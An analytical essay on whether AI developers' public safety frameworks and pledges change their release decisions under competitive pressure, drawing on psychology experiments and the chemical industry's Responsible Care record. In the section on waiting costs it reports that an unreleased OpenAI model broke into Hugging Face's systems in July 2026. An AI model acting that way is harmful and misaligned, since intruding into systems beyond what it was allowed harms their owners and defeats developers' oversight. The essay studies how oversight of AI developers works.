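# Do public safety commitments change what AI developers do under competitive pressure?

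## What developers have promised, and what would show that a promise mattered

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to restrict models that have them. In some cases they have also promised to stop building or releasing a model until they can make it safe. The best-known promises come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Most of the promises are voluntary. The same companies compete for customers, researchers and investors, and a company that pauses to keep a promise may lose some of each to a rival that does not. It is hard to find out whether the promises change what companies do under this pressure or only describe what they would have done anyway.

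A public pre-commitment ("commitment" for short) is a developer's public statement, made before a decision comes up, of what it will do if a stated condition is met. A private plan may have the same content, but outsiders can't compare it with what happened later.

A developer that publishes a forecast says what it expects to achieve but remains free to fall short. Anthropic published something close to a forecast in February 2026. It aimed to build, by January 2027, an in-house method for finding "jailbreaks" (ways of talking a model out of its safety rules) that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed and finished early, in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) classes such targets as public goals that the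 company will grade itself on, and states that they are not "hard commitments".

Unlike a commitment, a binding contract gives another party the right to enforce it. When the White House announced the first set of AI promises in 2023, the privacy group EPIC pointed out in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies* that the announcement included no way to hold the companies to their promises.

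### One commitment, from trigger to delay

The promises most relevant to competition are conditional. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls them if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place, and will delay if it needs time to do so. The primer's author helped develop the idea in 2023 and then encouraged companies to adopt it, so the primer is clear but not disinterested. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a fully worked version for biological and chemical weapons.

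The trigger is a capability level that OpenAI calls "High". A model reaches it if it gives a novice (someone with a basic technical background) real help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares that help with what the novice could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so repeating what a good search would have found that year does not count.

Before release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what an attacker could get from the model if its refusals failed. The biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions such as how to troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would be concerning. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether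 the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies.

If the model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards ready. Staff write a Safeguards Report that lists each way the model could cause severe harm, the protections against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. Protections might include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users, or giving access only to trusted people. OpenAI must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could train the model to stop refusing.

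The delay arises because OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI also promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

Applying OpenAI's framework takes a lot of judgement. The advisory group weighs the test scores "holistically" and decides what counts as sufficient, then OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects its recommendation, with a board committee overseeing the decision. Two honest people could disagree about whether OpenAI had kept its word on the same launch. The framework also contains a competitor clause, which lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the framework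 in August 2026, as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds.

### The main promises

- July 2023, the White House commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, as listed in ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). Fifteen companies had signed by the end of the year, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The text, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has eight parts: adversarial testing by insiders and outsiders; sharing information about risks; protecting unreleased weights; rewarding outsiders who report flaws; marking AI-generated sound and images; publishing models' capabilities and limits; research on social harms;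 and building AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies meant all this to last until regulation covered the same ground.
- September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version tied levels of capability to required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise to pause in February 2026.
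- 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The first version allowed OpenAI to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were on. The 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.
- May 2024, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. It began with autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also takes in large-scale manipulation and misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions.
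- May 2024, the Seoul commitments. Sixteen organisations signed at a summit in South Korea: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Each undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

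Several developers signed a further voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026.

These promises differ a good deal in strength. A company could run every test in the White House text, publish alarming results and launch the next day without breaking its commitments, because the text doesn't tie a bad result to a delay. The Seoul text does, but it lets each signatory set its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and change its approach later if it explains why in public. The strength of the promises therefore depends in large part on the companies' individual frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them.

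### What waiting costs

Competitive pressure is the revenue, talent, funding or influence that a developer expects to lose to rivals by waiting. OpenAI faced some of this pressure over GPT‑6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company cited Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and conceded that its new requirements slow its releases. A model held back earns no revenue from the public, while rivals keep releasing theirs. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week postponement substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

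The Astra decision might show that OpenAI's promises work, but it might also have been a response to a security incident. OpenAI dates its stricter requirements to July 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer with no published framework might also have held a model back after an incident like that.

### When a promise has changed a decision

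A promise changed a decision only if the developer would have acted otherwise without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the next best approach is to examine what did happen and how much it could reveal. For example, a developer that has promised an OpenAI-style delay and expects a rival to launch in six weeks has four possible outcomes.

- Kept at a cost: the new model crosses the threshold, the safeguards are not ready, and the developer waits while the rival launches.
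- Kept at no cost: the model stays below the threshold, or the safeguards are ready anyway, and the launch goes ahead on the planned day.
- Rewritten: the developer first changes the threshold or the required safeguard, then complies with the new text.
- Broken: the developer launches without the safeguard while the old text still stands.

A kept promise is weak evidence that commitments change behavior if the developer gave up nothing to keep it, and for a while there was probably little stronger evidence to find. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If that was right, the company had kept its promise to delay dangerous models without having any to delay. Telling whether a commitment constrains a developer or only describes what it would do anyway requires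 a case in which keeping the commitment would mean giving up something the developer would otherwise have taken.

But a promise may have changed what a developer did even if keeping it seems to require no sacrifice at launch. A developer that starts building safeguards a year ahead, because it has said publicly that it will need them, will have them ready on the day. The Carnegie primer counts this kind of planning among the main benefits of if-then commitments, and Anthropic says its own policy was a "forcing function". To judge whether a promise mattered, an outsider would therefore have to look at when the safety work began and what the company gave up to staff it.

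Even a promise kept at a real cost does not settle things. Amodei has defended Anthropic with a list of expensive choices, among them aggressive filtering of biology questions, delaying its model Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these cost Anthropic a lot but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced its hand, some of them not obvious to the public. Companies also wait without having promised to. In November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, nine months after it had withdrawn its unilateral promise to pause, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. (He had a public position to live up to, though: his essay was called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.)

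Revisions to these frameworks are hard to classify because all three leading companies have said, at the outset or since, that they would revise them as they learned more. A revision made long before any model comes near a threshold may simply be sensible. But if a company makes one the month before a launch that the old text would have blocked, that at least suggests someone found the old wording an obstacle.

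### Why the record misleads

Selection biases comparisons between companies that made a promise and companies that did not, because firms tend to promise what they already intend to do. Suppose five of ten developers would delay a dangerous model whatever they had said in public, and the other five never would. If the cautious five sign a pledge, every signatory will delay and no other company will, so the pledge will appear to work perfectly even though it changed no company's behavior.

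Some of the promises seem to cover things the companies would have done anyway. In the White House text, companies agreed to protect their unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", which they already had a commercial reason to do, and to build AI systems for society's greatest challenges, which is close to describing their existing business. Anthropic's current policy explicitly describes the company's own plans as those it expects to achieve whatever its rivals do, and says its roadmap goals should be "ambitious, yet achievable". This is a reasonable way to write promises one can keep, but it means that a high rate of kept promises is little evidence that making them changed what the companies did.

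The other difficulty is that the decision itself happens indoors. Four kinds of observer might catch part of it.

The public sees only what the company publishes. OpenAI promises to disclose its test results and reasoning for "major deployments", with any redactions it thinks necessary. This promise doesn't cover a model that OpenAI decides not to release, so the most revealing decisions can leave the least public evidence. The Seoul text likewise lets signatories withhold sensitive commercial information when the harm of disclosure would be disproportionate to the benefit.

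OpenAI's employees are better placed to notice, at least in principle, when leadership has overruled the advisory group. Within limits, they can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, and they can report suspected violations.

Outside evaluators see only what the developer shows them. OpenAI brings them in when it judges that a deployment warrants it and when suitable testing is "available and feasible". Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to its systems, records and staff, would see much more. Amodei has called for a law requiring them.

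Regulators could demand the rest if legislators gave them the power. When the Seoul commitments came out, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain wanted regulators to be able to compel access to models and block unsafe releases, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. The researchers were thinking of how medicines are regulated, where the regulator decides whether a product can be sold.

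Without that kind of access, outsiders can struggle to establish even what a company decided. When Anthropic announced its delay in November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company was pausing the general release of new advanced models. Mathur reported that it was postponing pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. These are different decisions that would set the company back in different ways, and a reader of only one article would not have known that the reports differed.

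## What making a promise public does to an individual

Researchers who study individuals can avoid the selection bias that distorts comparisons between companies by choosing at random which volunteers make a promise, then comparing what the two groups do. Their volunteers are mostly students, dieters and patients, who are very different from the people who run AI companies. But people still decide whether to release a model, and sometimes one person makes the promise, as when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to admit outside evaluators.

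A promise might change what someone does because they want to act consistently with what they have said, fear looking bad, or would feel guilty about letting down someone who relied on them. A promise can also serve as a plan, because it settles in advance what to do when a certain moment comes.

Psychologists usually report the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals vary within the groups. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

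### Consistency and embarrassment

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, asked 101 students at New York University which of three lines matched another line in length. The right answer was easy to see, but on two thirds of the lines, each student was first shown or told the same wrong answer from three other people. In one version, these people were accomplices in the room. In the other, students sat behind partitions and saw fake answers light up on a panel. Each student judged two sets of 18 lines and so had 24 chances to go along with a wrong answer.

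Some students wrote down their own answer before they learned what the others had chosen. The average number of mistakes depended on what then happened to the note:

| What the student did with the first answer | Behind partitions | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing down | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Wrote it on a pad, then erased it | 3.90 | not tested |
| Wrote it on an unsigned sheet and later threw it away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
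| Signed the sheet and handed it in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Among the students behind partitions, a little under half of the total improvement came from writing on the erasable pad, which nobody else would read. This fits the idea that students wanted to be consistent with themselves, although the pad may also have stopped them from misremembering their first answer. The rest seems to depend on an audience, or at least a lasting record.

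It is hard to say whether being watched or leaving a permanent record matters more, because the unsigned sheet worked at least as well as the signed one, even though students knew that nobody would collect it. Deutsch and Gerard guessed that writing in a form they couldn't erase made students feel that others could see it. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and each of these groups had only 11 to 13 students. If the guess is wrong, the permanent record may matter more.

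An executive who wants to wait while every rival launches is in a somewhat similar position to these students, but the students gave up only some comfort by sticking to their answers. In a further condition, the experimenters offered theatre tickets to the groups that made the fewest errors. Students behind partitions then made 12.47 errors on average, against 5.92 without the offer, and seven of the 15 mentioned an obligation to their group. None of the students in this condition wrote anything down first, so the experiment doesn't show whether a commitment would have kept them from giving in to that obligation.

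*Committed Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of other studies), found that committing to a social norm, for example by signing an oath, made people slightly more honest, while feeling committed to other people made them slightly less honest. If an employee has made a promise to the public but is also loyal to colleagues who want to launch, that loyalty might weaken the promise's effect.

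The broader theory that people need to be consistent has also lost some support. In one standard test, researchers get people to argue for a view they don't hold and check whether their opinions move towards it. The largest multi-laboratory attempt to reproduce this shift failed, as Sleegers (2024) discusses in *When Replication Fails*. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2026) reports another failed attempt, this time to repeat Ariely and Wertenbroch's well-known experiment on using deadlines to limit procrastination. Neither test involved a public promise, so the failures count more against the textbook explanation than against the claim that public promises affect behaviour.

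Outside the laboratory, researchers have often used commitments to encourage people to save energy or otherwise help the environment. Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues (2013) reviewed this work in *Commitment and Behavior Change* and called the results mixed. Commitments seemed to help with several kinds of behavior, especially when combined with other measures, but such combinations make it difficult to tell how much of the effect came from the promise. For example, a household that signs a pledge and also gets weekly feedback on its electricity use might have cut back because of the feedback.

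People also have to be willing to sign. *Public Commitment Making as a Structural Solution in Social Dilemmas* (Lokhorst, van Dijk and Staats, 2009) examined when group members would choose to set up a system of public commitments. People who generally distrust others were likely to choose one under some conditions, which is mildly encouraging for competing AI developers, who may distrust one another.

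### Reporting progress to other people

Once a promise is public, other people can ask how it is going. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) pooled 138 experiments with almost 20,000 participants. In each, researchers randomly chose which participants to prompt to track their progress towards a goal, usually a health goal such as losing weight or controlling blood pressure.

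Overall, tracking progress had a small-to-medium effect on whether people reached their goal (*d* = 0.40). The effect was larger when they reported their progress to someone (0.47) or tracked it in public, for example by weighing themselves in front of a class (0.55), than when they kept it private (0.19).

This is probably the best evidence that an audience helps, but it has weaknesses. The gap between public and private tracking comes mostly from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Harkin and colleagues couldn't tell whether people felt accountable, wanted to look good or were doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. There were signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, and a statistical correction for this cut the overall effect from 0.40 to 0.19. Harkin and colleagues think the correction goes too far, and the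 larger studies alone gave 0.33.

The effect also depends on what people track. Tracking a behavior changed that behavior (0.79) but had no reliable effect on the outcome people wanted (0.14). People who tracked the outcome improved it (0.62) without reliably changing any particular behavior (0.17). A dieter who counts snacks will probably eat fewer of them but won't necessarily lose weight. By analogy, a developer that reports how many safety tests it runs may run more tests without making its models safer.

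Tracking a behavior sometimes backfires. In a 2008 trial by Carli and colleagues, which the meta-analysis cites, people who used a meter to track their ultraviolet exposure spent more time in the sun and got more sunburn than people without one.

### Guilt and keeping one's word

Promises reliably increase cooperation in experimental games, but economists disagree about why. One explanation is that people feel guilty about disappointing the expectations their promises create. The other is that people simply prefer to keep their word. These explanations are hard to tell apart because a promise usually raises expectations.

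Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated them in an experiment with 192 students in Jena, Germany. Each round of the game had four steps.

1. Two students exchanged short messages by computer. In 79% of cases a student promised to be generous if chosen to decide.
2. The computer picked one of the two as the decider.
3. Half of the deciders got a new partner and could read the messages that this partner had exchanged with someone else. The partners never learned whether a swap had taken place.
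4. The decider either took 14 euros and left the partner with nothing, or took 10 euros and gave the partner a five-in-six chance of winning 12.

Keeping a promise cost four euros. Partners didn't know about the swap, so those who had received a promise still expected generosity, regardless of who now made the decision. If people keep promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing others, deciders should have treated a new partner who had received someone else's promise about as well as a partner they had made a promise to.

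Among deciders who had made a promise, 73% were generous when they still had their original partner, but only 54% were when they had a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. Yet the deciders thought both kinds of partner expected about the same thing. Among deciders with a new partner, whether that partner had received a promise made almost no difference to how often they were generous.

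Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word to the person they gave it to. Ismayilov describes continuing disagreement about the guilt explanation. Even in this experiment, deciders who thought their partner expected generosity were more likely to be generous, though this may only mean that generous people assume others can predict their generosity.

A safety framework is a promise to the public, so breaking it lets down no particular partner. The game didn't test promises made to a crowd, and a large audience may make up for the lack of a specific partner. But somebody else's promise had little effect on the students, which is a bad sign for promises that pass from one manager to the next.

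The game also shows that a high rate of kept promises can overstate the effect of promising. In a separate comparison, 74% of deciders were generous when students could exchange messages first, compared with 51% when they couldn't. Communication made a real difference, even though generosity came at a real cost to the decider. But most of the generous deciders would probably have been generous without promising anything.

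### A plan tied to a cue

Someone who wants to take medicine regularly might decide, "When I finish breakfast, I will take my tablets." Psychologists call this kind of if-then plan an implementation intention. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the plan strongly links a cue to a response, so the cue prompts the person to act without having to decide again on the day.

*Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit* (Gollwitzer and Brandstatter, 1997) found that people completed difficult goals about three times as often when they had planned when and where to act. That study was correlational, so the planners may just have been more motivated. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found that such plans had a medium-to-large benefit (*d* = 0.65) over having the goal alone. Silicon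 Canals reports that a 2024 meta-analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer covered 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66.

The commitments in safety frameworks take the same if-then form, but these findings give only limited support to publishing them. On this account, an if-then plan doesn't need an audience, so if a framework helps a developer by settling in advance what to do, a private plan might work nearly as well. Ajzen, Czasch and Flood (2009), in *From Intentions to Behavior*, tested a rival idea, that these plans work because making one creates a sense of commitment. If they are right, the promise may matter more than the cue that triggers the plan.

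The cue is also much less clear in a safety framework. Anyone can tell when breakfast is over, but OpenAI's advisory group has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. People therefore still have a decision to make when the plan is supposed to take effect, and they know what the company could lose if they say yes. These plans also don't create motivation. According to Silicon Canals, the evidence is generally stronger for people who already have a goal that matters to them.

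### When being noticed leads to less work

Telling others about a goal can also make a person work less hard at it. Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues studied goals that are part of an identity, such as becoming a lawyer, in *When Intentions Go Public* (2009). Their theory is that people who want an identity collect signs that they have it. If someone else notices one of those signs, even a stated intention to become a lawyer, the person feels closer to being one and has less need to do the work.

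In one experiment, 49 psychology students wrote down two study intentions for the coming week. The experimenter read some students' intentions and told the rest that the page was in the questionnaire by mistake and would be thrown away. A week later, students whose intentions had not been read reported acting on each one on an average of 2.7 days, compared with 1.9 days for students whose intentions had been read (*d* = 0.60).

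The second experiment measured work directly. Law students said how strongly they intended to make the most of educational opportunities, and the experimenter either checked the answer with them or had them drop it into a box anonymously. They then had 45 minutes to work on legal cases and could stop early. The 30 students in the analysis worked for an average of 41.5 minutes if the experimenter had checked their answer and 45.7 minutes if they had submitted it anonymously (*d* = 1.10).

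The third study tested whether the effect depends on caring about the identity. Psychology students who had said they intended to watch recordings of therapy got the chance to watch one. Among those who wanted to be clinical psychologists, students whose intention had been noticed stopped watching about five minutes sooner than those whose intention had not (*d* = 0.68). Being noticed made no difference among students who wanted other careers. The gap was over 11 minutes for the most committed students (*d* = 2.96), but that comparison involved only 13 people, and effects that large in tiny samples rarely hold up.

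In the last experiment, law students who told a group about their intentions felt more like jurists afterward, as the theory predicts.

The experiments found effects in the same direction, and two of them measured real behavior, so they deserve to be taken seriously. But they are small, and some of the results only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Direct replications are hard to find. Glessmer (2025), in *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?*, looked for follow-up work and concluded that there was no clear answer yet.

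The closest study found was by Lalot and colleagues (2019), on environmental behavior. People who saw themselves as green generally had stronger intentions to act green. But the link disappeared among those who had already done a lot and learned that a majority shared their values. This fits the idea that people ease off once they feel they have become the kind of person they want to be, though the study measured intentions rather than behavior.

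These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that public tracking helps. The students' audience noticed an intention, while the dieters' audience heard about progress. It seems easier to feel finished after announcing a diet than after being weighed in front of a class. Nobody appears to have directly compared the effects of sharing an intention and reporting progress.

If the effect carries over to AI, publishing a safety framework could be riskier than it looks, because an executive who wants to run a responsible company gets some of the credit when the framework comes out, before anyone has built the safeguards. Regular public reports on those safeguards would be a sensible precaution.

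### Who is watching

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify oneself to others. They found that people tend to think more carefully when they don't know the audience's views, and to conform to those views when they do. Gollwitzer and colleagues note that other features of the audience, such as its competence and power, change how strongly a public commitment affects someone.

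A good argument for an impartial observer is that executives considering a launch can easily guess what their investors and the campaigners opposing it want, so either audience mainly tells them which conclusion to defend. An evaluator who might decide either way gives them more reason to look for flaws in their own case. Making a decision more public doesn't have this effect if everyone watching has already taken a side.

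### What a release decision lacks

Together, these experiments suggest that people are most likely to keep a promise when they make the decision themselves, made the promise to a particular person and already want the result. It also helps if the moment to act is obvious and other people hear regularly about progress. A release decision can lack nearly all of these conditions. A group usually makes the decision, and some members may have joined after the promise.

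Developers also have far more money at stake, since a release can be worth billions. Keeping a promise cost Vanberg's students only four euros, and 27% of those who still faced the person they had promised broke their word. The temptation to break a promise presumably grows with the money, but the potential embarrassment also grows when the whole industry is watching, and these experiments can't show which grows faster.

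Promises probably also weaken with time. The students in Jena kept or broke theirs within minutes of making them, whereas Anthropic's unilateral promise to pause was more than two years old when the company dropped it.

An executive can also find better excuses than a student can. A student has no good argument that two lines of different lengths are the same, but an executive can argue that the safeguards are probably sufficient, or that a rival's model will do more harm if it is released first. Both arguments may be true. An executive who believes them can release a model without feeling that they have broken their word, so neither guilt nor the wish to be consistent would do much to stop them.

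A developer could restore some of the missing conditions by having a named executive make the promise to a named outsider, specify the test score that triggers a delay, and report every month on whether the safeguards are ready. That would make the decision more like those researchers have studied, although the money at stake would not change.

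## Why a company's promise works differently from a person's

Making a named executive responsible for a safety promise helps only if that executive still has the job when the company must decide whether to keep it. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI reassigned the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following year to become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI then put governance under its Safety Advisory Group, the panel that judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. The group's leadership rotates every year, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. The rotation also makes it fairly likely that whoever leads the group when the promise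 becomes hard to keep will have inherited it from someone else.

According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had split the team's work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told TNW that its research leaders for each area of risk reported to the head of safety.

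Turnover matters because people seem to feel bound mainly by promises they made themselves, as Vanberg's experiment suggested. But honoring a predecessor's promise is at least part of a new safety chief's job.

Embarrassment is also a weaker motive for a company, because the bad press from a broken promise falls on the company as a whole, and each person involved can think somebody else made the decision. The wish to be consistent is weaker too, because a company can revise its promise. Deutsch and Gerard's students had to stand by a written answer or contradict it, whereas a company's leaders can vote to change the policy and then launch the model in full compliance with the new version. They also answer to investors, who never made the promise and may have bought their shares expecting fast growth.

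Of the mechanisms that help people keep promises, planning carries over best to companies, because a company can tie an action to the event that should trigger it more firmly than a person can. It can put a test on the release checklist, pay someone to run it and refuse to schedule a launch until that person signs off. This works even if nobody feels guilty. But planning is also the mechanism that depends least on the promise being public.

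### Groups compete harder than individuals

Companies usually make large decisions in groups, and groups tend to compete harder than individuals do. Psychologists often study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both compete than if both cooperate. Two developers deciding whether to wait for safeguards may face similar payoffs.

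In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) pooled 130 comparisons between individuals and groups in situations that mix shared and conflicting interests. Groups were generally more competitive. The gap was larger when group members made a single decision together, when the two sides' interests conflicted severely, and when participants could communicate freely. The first two conditions describe a release decision during a race. The gap was smaller when the experimenters had the opponent answer cooperation with cooperation and competition with competition. This is mildly encouraging, since rival developers can respond to one another's moves.

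A later experiment helps explain why groups compete. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, had 236 students at the University of Southampton play one round of the game for money. Each student talked by video with an opponent for a minute, then chose whether to cooperate. Some students played for themselves, and others belonged to groups of three that would share their winnings. The experimenters told half of the students that they would later discuss their choice with the two people on their own side of the laboratory, and told the rest that nobody would learn what they chose.

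| Share of competitive choices | Playing for themselves | Playing for a group |
|---|---|---|
| Choice stays private | 17% | 26% |
| Expect to discuss it with their own side | 14% | 50% |

Expecting to discuss their choices with their own side made little difference to students who played for themselves, but it nearly doubled competition among those who played for a group. Students in groups were also much more likely to think their side wanted them to compete, and this belief predicted their choices mainly when they expected that discussion.

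The result complicates the case for accountability, because an executive who has made a public promise answers to colleagues as well as to the public. Those colleagues have worked on the model for a year, and the executive will see them again next week. If they want to launch, more accountability to them makes the promise harder to keep. The experiment is limited, though, because all the students were women at one British university, each had only about a pound at stake, and the key result only just reached statistical significance.

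Wildschut and Insko (2025) found a smaller gap in a larger experiment, reported in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*. Among 398 students who made a single choice without talking to anyone, 74% competed when they thought they were choosing as part of a group, compared with 63% when they chose for themselves. The students in groups cared more about earning more than the other side, which statistically explained part of the gap. Players given more power over the payoffs were also more likely to compete than players given less (80% against 65%). If that carries over to AI, a developer with a lead might compete harder, even though it would risk less by waiting.

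Wildschut and Insko list several explanations for why groups compete. Members may distrust another group more than they would distrust a person, encourage each other to be greedy, use the group to avoid blame, or feel pressure to favor their own side. They can also justify selfishness as being for their colleagues' sake. This last explanation bears on whether conscientious executives are enough of a safeguard. In earlier studies they cite, people prone to guilt competed less than others when playing for themselves, but more than others when playing for a group and thinking about its welfare.

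Discussion can also push a group away from what most of its members first wanted. In a study of three-person groups that Wildschut and colleagues describe, each member made a choice alone before the group talked until it agreed. Groups in which two members had initially wanted to compete did so 91% of the time, while groups in which two had wanted to cooperate did so only 48% of the time. A leadership team could similarly talk itself into launching even if most of its members would privately prefer to wait. However, the groups in the study were playing a game, and the minority had no public promise to argue against.

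### Following the policy without achieving its purpose

A company can also adopt a promised policy formally while changing little in its day-to-day practice, which sociologists call decoupling. For example, a developer might publish a rule that risky models need a safety review, then release one before the reviewers have finished.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that another kind of failure has become more common and matters more, in which an organization does what its policy requires but the required activity does little to achieve the policy's purpose. For example, a developer might run every biological test in its framework, write every report and train its model to refuse dangerous questions, yet have safeguards that a determined attacker could get past in an afternoon. The developer would have kept its promise, and the promise would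 have changed its staff's daily work.

This form is likely where people can't easily tell whether an activity is working. Safety testing seems a good candidate, because the catastrophes it is meant to prevent are rare or have never happened, so a weak test can look as successful as a strong one for years. Bromley and Powell expect organizations in this position to grow more complicated internally, keep reforming themselves and often divert resources from their main goals. The repeated reorganizations of OpenAI's Preparedness work fit that description, but very fast growth alone could also explain them.

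An auditor with a copy of the policy and access to the records can find out whether a developer skipped a required test. But judging whether the test was any good takes someone who understands the models and is free to try things the policy doesn't mention.

### What happened to pledges in other industries

The most closely studied voluntary safety pledge comes from the chemical industry. Accidents in the 1980s, above all a leak that killed thousands of people at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of the public that viewed it favorably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. It included more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and graded their own progress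 in an annual report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the program but had never done so.

Apart from its compulsory adoption, the program is quite similar to AI safety frameworks. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, could measure what the program achieved because federal law already required factories to report their toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

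Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than other companies, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for lasting differences between companies, but that analysis relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The evidence that the program slowed its members' improvement is therefore weak, but the lack of any sign that it helped is more convincing.

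Two further results are relevant to AI pledges. The companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, but they also polluted more for their size. A signature may therefore tell outsiders little about which companies are careful, whereas the usual worry is that only careful companies sign. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Toxic emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully have pointed to great progress since it signed. The American Chemistry Council, as the trade association is now called, still presents members' progress this way. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% cut in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017, which means little without a figure for non-members.

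King and Lenox also found that after 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members kept improving at the same rate as before. They suggest the program may have drawn public attention to non-members. If so, the pledge partly protected members from scrutiny, because it made careful and careless members look alike to anyone who couldn't inspect them.

To fix this, the industry brought in outside auditors. By 2002 it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a security program with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compared members with other chemical plants before and after that change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no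 discernible effect on emissions on average. The result may not be very robust, since an earlier draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) had found a decline. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, studied accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

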